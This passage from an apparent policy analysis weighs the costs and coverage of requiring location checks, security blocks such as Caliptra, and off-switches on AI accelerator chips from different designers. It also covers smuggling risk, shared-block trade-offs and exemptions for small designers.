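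The main review is also specific to each design. An attacker could look for a route through the chip that avoids every block and write programs that use only that route. To rule this out, Petrie proposes auditing the finished layout to check that several blocks control every path for computation and data. Reviewers would also take apart and photograph a sample of manufactured chips, in case someone changed the layout on its way to the factory. The layout is among a designer's most valuable secrets, so each designer would have to agree on terms for the audit. Each new layout would need another audit.

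Petrie would also hardwire the licence issuer's public key into the circuit so that nobody could replace it later. But a stolen issuing key would then work until the chips wore out. Using different keys for different batches or designers would limit the damage, but the issuer would have more keys to guard.

The cost of running the licensing system, by contrast, rises with the number of chips but hardly at all with the number of designers. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and each block needed two licences a day, the issuer would have to sign 20 billion a day, or about 230,000 a second, whether the chips came from one company or five.

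### A cut-off for adding a designer

A simple model compares the benefit of binding a designer with the cost. Let *s* be the designer's share of computing power, *V* the yearly value of covering all chips, and *F* the yearly fixed cost of one more designer, including the regulator's work. If the value of coverage rises in proportion to the share, binding the designer is worthwhile when

*s* × *V* > *F*, or *s* > *F* / *V*.

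The cut-off share is *F* / *V*. The table assumes that full coverage is worth $1 billion a year. Its costs are made up, except that about $1 million of the $3 million in the first row is the published upper estimate for location firmware. The last column uses shares of new computing power in the third quarter of 2025 and leaves out Huawei, which an American law can't easily bind.

| Feature | Illustrative yearly cost per designer | Cut-off share | Designers above it |
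|---|---|---|---|
| Location check on chips that have keys | $3 million | 0.3% | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; probably others with under 1% |
| New key-holding block | $30 million | 3% | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD |
| Hardened off-switch | $100 million | 10% | Nvidia, Google |

The cheaper the feature, the more designers it makes sense to bind. If a government insists on the strongest feature, it may be able to justify binding only the two largest companies, but if it accepts pings, it can include almost every designer.

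Nobody knows the value of *V*, but the formula gives the minimum that would justify the cost of including a given designer. For a designer with 2% of the market, a $3 million cost is worthwhile if full coverage is worth more than $150 million a year. If the cost is $30 million, full coverage must be worth more than $1.5 billion a year.

The cost should be counted per design. If Google's four new systems each needed $30 million of separate work, its cut-off would be 12%, well below its 21% share. At $100 million each, the cut-off would be 40% and Google would fail the test. Few regulators would exempt the second-largest designer just because it makes many products, so the higher cut-off is mainly a reason to let one review cover closely related chips.

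For large designers, these sums are small next to the price of the chips. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 would be about 680,000 chips if each drew as much power as a seventh-generation TPU. At the TPU's price of about $12,000, those chips would cost about $8 billion. A $3 million feature would add about $4 to each chip, and a $100 million feature would add about $150, a little over 1% of the price. A start-up making 10,000 chips would pay $300 a chip for the $3 million feature and $10,000 a chip for the $100 million one.

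Delay could cost a large designer much more than the engineering would. If a mandate delayed OpenAI's chips by three months, about $2 billion of hardware would arrive late. Applying a hardware requirement only to designs that haven't gone to the factory would avoid most of this, but another year or so of chips would lack the feature.

### When evaders can choose their chips

The model assumes that exempting a designer with 2% of computing power loses 2% of the value of coverage. That is plausible if everyone keeps buying the same chips as before, but smugglers would look for whichever good chip had no check. The useful measure is therefore how many exempt chips they could buy.

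Suppose that evaders want 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for about three clusters that could each complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. Call this number *E*, and let *A* be the number of a designer's chips that they could buy if the designer were exempt. If *A* is less than *E* and there is no other source, the exemption loses *A* / *E* of the mandate's value. Binding the designer is then worthwhile when

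*A* > *E* × *F* / *V*.

For the $30 million feature, the cut-off is 100,000 × 0.03, or 3,000 H100-equivalents a year. The share rule gave a cut-off of 3% of sales. If designers sell about 20 million H100-equivalents a quarter in mid-2027, as the trend implies, 3% would be 2.4 million a year, which is 800 times as high.

The two rules can give opposite answers for the same company. Amazon passes the 3% share test with 6%, but outsiders can't buy a Trainium, so *A* is close to zero and an inventory would be enough for export control. Intel fails the share test, since it would have had little more than 1% even if it had met its sales target for Gaudi. But it sells to outsiders and has written off unsold stock. If smugglers could get a tenth of even 100,000 Gaudis, they would have 10,000 chips, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's.

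Smugglers may not want Gaudis, because Chinese developers know Nvidia's software much better. *A* should therefore count only chips that an evader could use. That number could rise after a mandate, though. If every Nvidia GPU had a check and Gaudis didn't, evaders would have more reason to learn to use Gaudis.

The value of binding one designer also depends on who else is exempt. Suppose evaders want 100,000 chips and two exempt designers could each supply 150,000 usable ones. Binding only one designer would achieve nothing, because evaders could get all their chips from the other, while binding both would remove the whole supply. A regulator that judged each company separately could decide against binding either, even if binding both were worth ten times the cost.

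Chips already in use count as exempt too. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025. If 2.5% of those changed hands in a year without a check, they would supply all 100,000. Under these assumptions, spending $30 million on a small designer's new security block would be a waste until Nvidia added location checks to its older GPUs. That update should come first, and it is also the cheapest kind of work.

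### Sharing the work through Caliptra

Caliptra is the most developed attempt to avoid building the same security hardware many times. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and a non-profit, the CHIPS Alliance, publishes the circuit design and firmware for free. Caliptra gives a chip an identity, measures its firmware and signs a report on the result. Google's Partha Ranganathan, quoted by the Open Compute Project, the data-centre hardware group that issues the specification, said the aim was to "collectively harden a robust IP block" (a ready-made piece of chip design).

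Caliptra 1.0 came out in February 2024 and version 2.0 in April 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). Version 2.0 added signatures designed to withstand quantum computers and a small processor for chip-specific firmware, which would be a natural place for code that answers a ping. Outside auditors have examined the circuit design and firmware. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 in October 2025.

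No designer appears to have named an accelerator that ships with Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' early article *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips that suppliers sold to their data centres. ABI Research, a market-analysis firm, later noted that no vendor had announced a product line with it, and expected progress to speed up in 2026. Axiado has named a product, but its chip controls and secures servers and doesn't run AI models. Companies often say little about their security hardware, so some accelerators may contain Caliptra unannounced, but a regulator can't assume so.

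Open security hardware has been slow to reach products before. In *OpenTitan shipping in production*, Google announced in March 2026 that OpenTitan, an open design for a stand-alone security chip, had reached commercial Chromebooks after seven years of work. lowRISC, a non-profit that helps develop it, said Google expected to have it in data centres later that year.

Caliptra would cut only part of the cost of a new designer. The CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use the code unmodified, but fitting it into a chip's physical layout is outside the project's scope. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the $30 million for a new key-holding block consists of $12 million to design and check the block, $10 million to fit it into the chip, and $8 million to review the finished product and run its verification service. If six designers shared the design and checking cost, each would pay $2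 million of it. Each designer's total would fall to $20 million, and the cut-off share would fall from 3% to 2%, about what OpenAI might have in 2027.

The cost of fitting Caliptra into each chip could also fall. At an October 2026 conference, a Marvell engineer helped present a common method for passing keys between Caliptra and other parts of a chip (CHIPS Alliance (2026)). If design partners such as Marvell and Broadcom learned to install the block once, later customers would presumably pay less.

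A regulator also has to avoid accidentally raising the cost of including a security block. lowRISC reports that, under European Commission guidance, adding a high-security block to a complex chip doesn't automatically put the chip in a stricter product category. If it did, a designer could reduce its paperwork by leaving the block out.

### The price of a shared block

If every designer used Caliptra, one flaw could defeat the checks on all their chips. Mixing it with other open designs wouldn't necessarily help, because Caliptra already reuses parts of OpenTitan.

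Sharing one security block among designers can still be the better choice against smugglers. Suppose that any block has a 2.5% chance each year of a serious break. If four designers use four independent blocks, the chance that at least one breaks in a given year is 9.6%, and smugglers need only one source of unchecked chips. With a shared block, the chance is 2.5%, and it may be lower because more people examine the same design.

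A treaty on training runs is safer if companies use different blocks. The chance that four independent blocks all break in one year is about one in 2.6 million, so inspectors would nearly always have some trustworthy readings. If the companies share one block, there is a 2.5% chance each year that inspectors would lose the readings from every company at once, and each side might then suspect the other of exploiting the gap.

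To repair a flaw, the Caliptra project can issue corrected firmware, but each designer would have to test it on its own chips and send out a signed update. For the off-switch, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block in one chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. An attacker would then need several unrelated breakthroughs, though reviewers would have several designs to check.

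Caliptra's governance is another problem. Its four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so a law that required Caliptra by name would let three of the companies it binds decide how the required block develops. Amazon, one of their main competitors, has no founder's vote. A regulator could reduce their control by requiring the published standards that Caliptra follows for identity and attestation reports, and accepting any block that meets them. One verification program could then read every designer's reports. A flaw in one block wouldn't affect every designer, but each would again pay for its own block and review.

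### Rules that set only the result

A government could require only that a chip's designer or owner be able to show whether the chip has gone to a forbidden country, without specifying how. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act comes close to this. Such a rule suits designers whose chips have no key, and it avoids tying the law to a technology that might fail.

The regulator would need more staff and time to allow this freedom, because it would have to judge every method separately. It would have to decide, for example, whether two inspections a year were as good as a daily ping. It couldn't reuse much of its work on one company for the next. Companies would also tend to choose the cheapest method that the regulator accepted, so coverage might be broad but the checks weak.

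A compromise would be a rule that sets a required result and approves one method of achieving it in advance. A designer that used a reviewed design block and the standard report format would pass with a short check, and others could propose a different method at their own expense. Large companies with unusual chips could afford to seek approval for their own methods, while small ones would probably use the approved one.

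### Exempting small designers

Fixed costs weigh most on small designers, so lawmakers may want to exempt them. Exempting companies below a certain market share works badly because the market is growing so fast. The table compares this exemption with other kinds, using the mid-2027 trend of 80 million H100-equivalents a year and invented limits.

| Exemption | Illustrative limit | What evaders might buy in a year | Main weakness |
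|---|---|---|---|
| Small market share | Under 1% | Up to 800,000 H100-equivalents from each exempt company | The limit grows with the market |
| Few sales to outsiders | 3,000 H100-equivalents a year | Up to 30,000 from ten exempt companies | A company could split itself to stay under the limit |
| Late start | First year of sales | Everything sold in that year | Those chips may never get the feature |
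| Records only | No chip feature, but named buyers | Whatever buyers resell in secret | The records may end at the first resale |

A 1% exemption could let one company sell enough unchecked hardware for 25 clusters of 32,000 H100-equivalents. Under the much tighter limit on outside sales, ten companies selling the maximum would together supply slightly less than one such cluster needs. The regulator would have to count affiliated companies as one, and lower the limit if many more companies qualified.

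The limit also leaves captive chips alone, which suits export controls but not a treaty on training runs.

Even exempt companies should have to keep sales records, because the records cost little and show when a company is outgrowing its exemption. A start-up with 10,000 chips could list its buyers for much less per chip than the $300 that a location check might cost. If its sales suddenly tripled after the mandate took effect, with most of the new orders coming from unfamiliar resellers in one country, the regulator would know to check those resellers.
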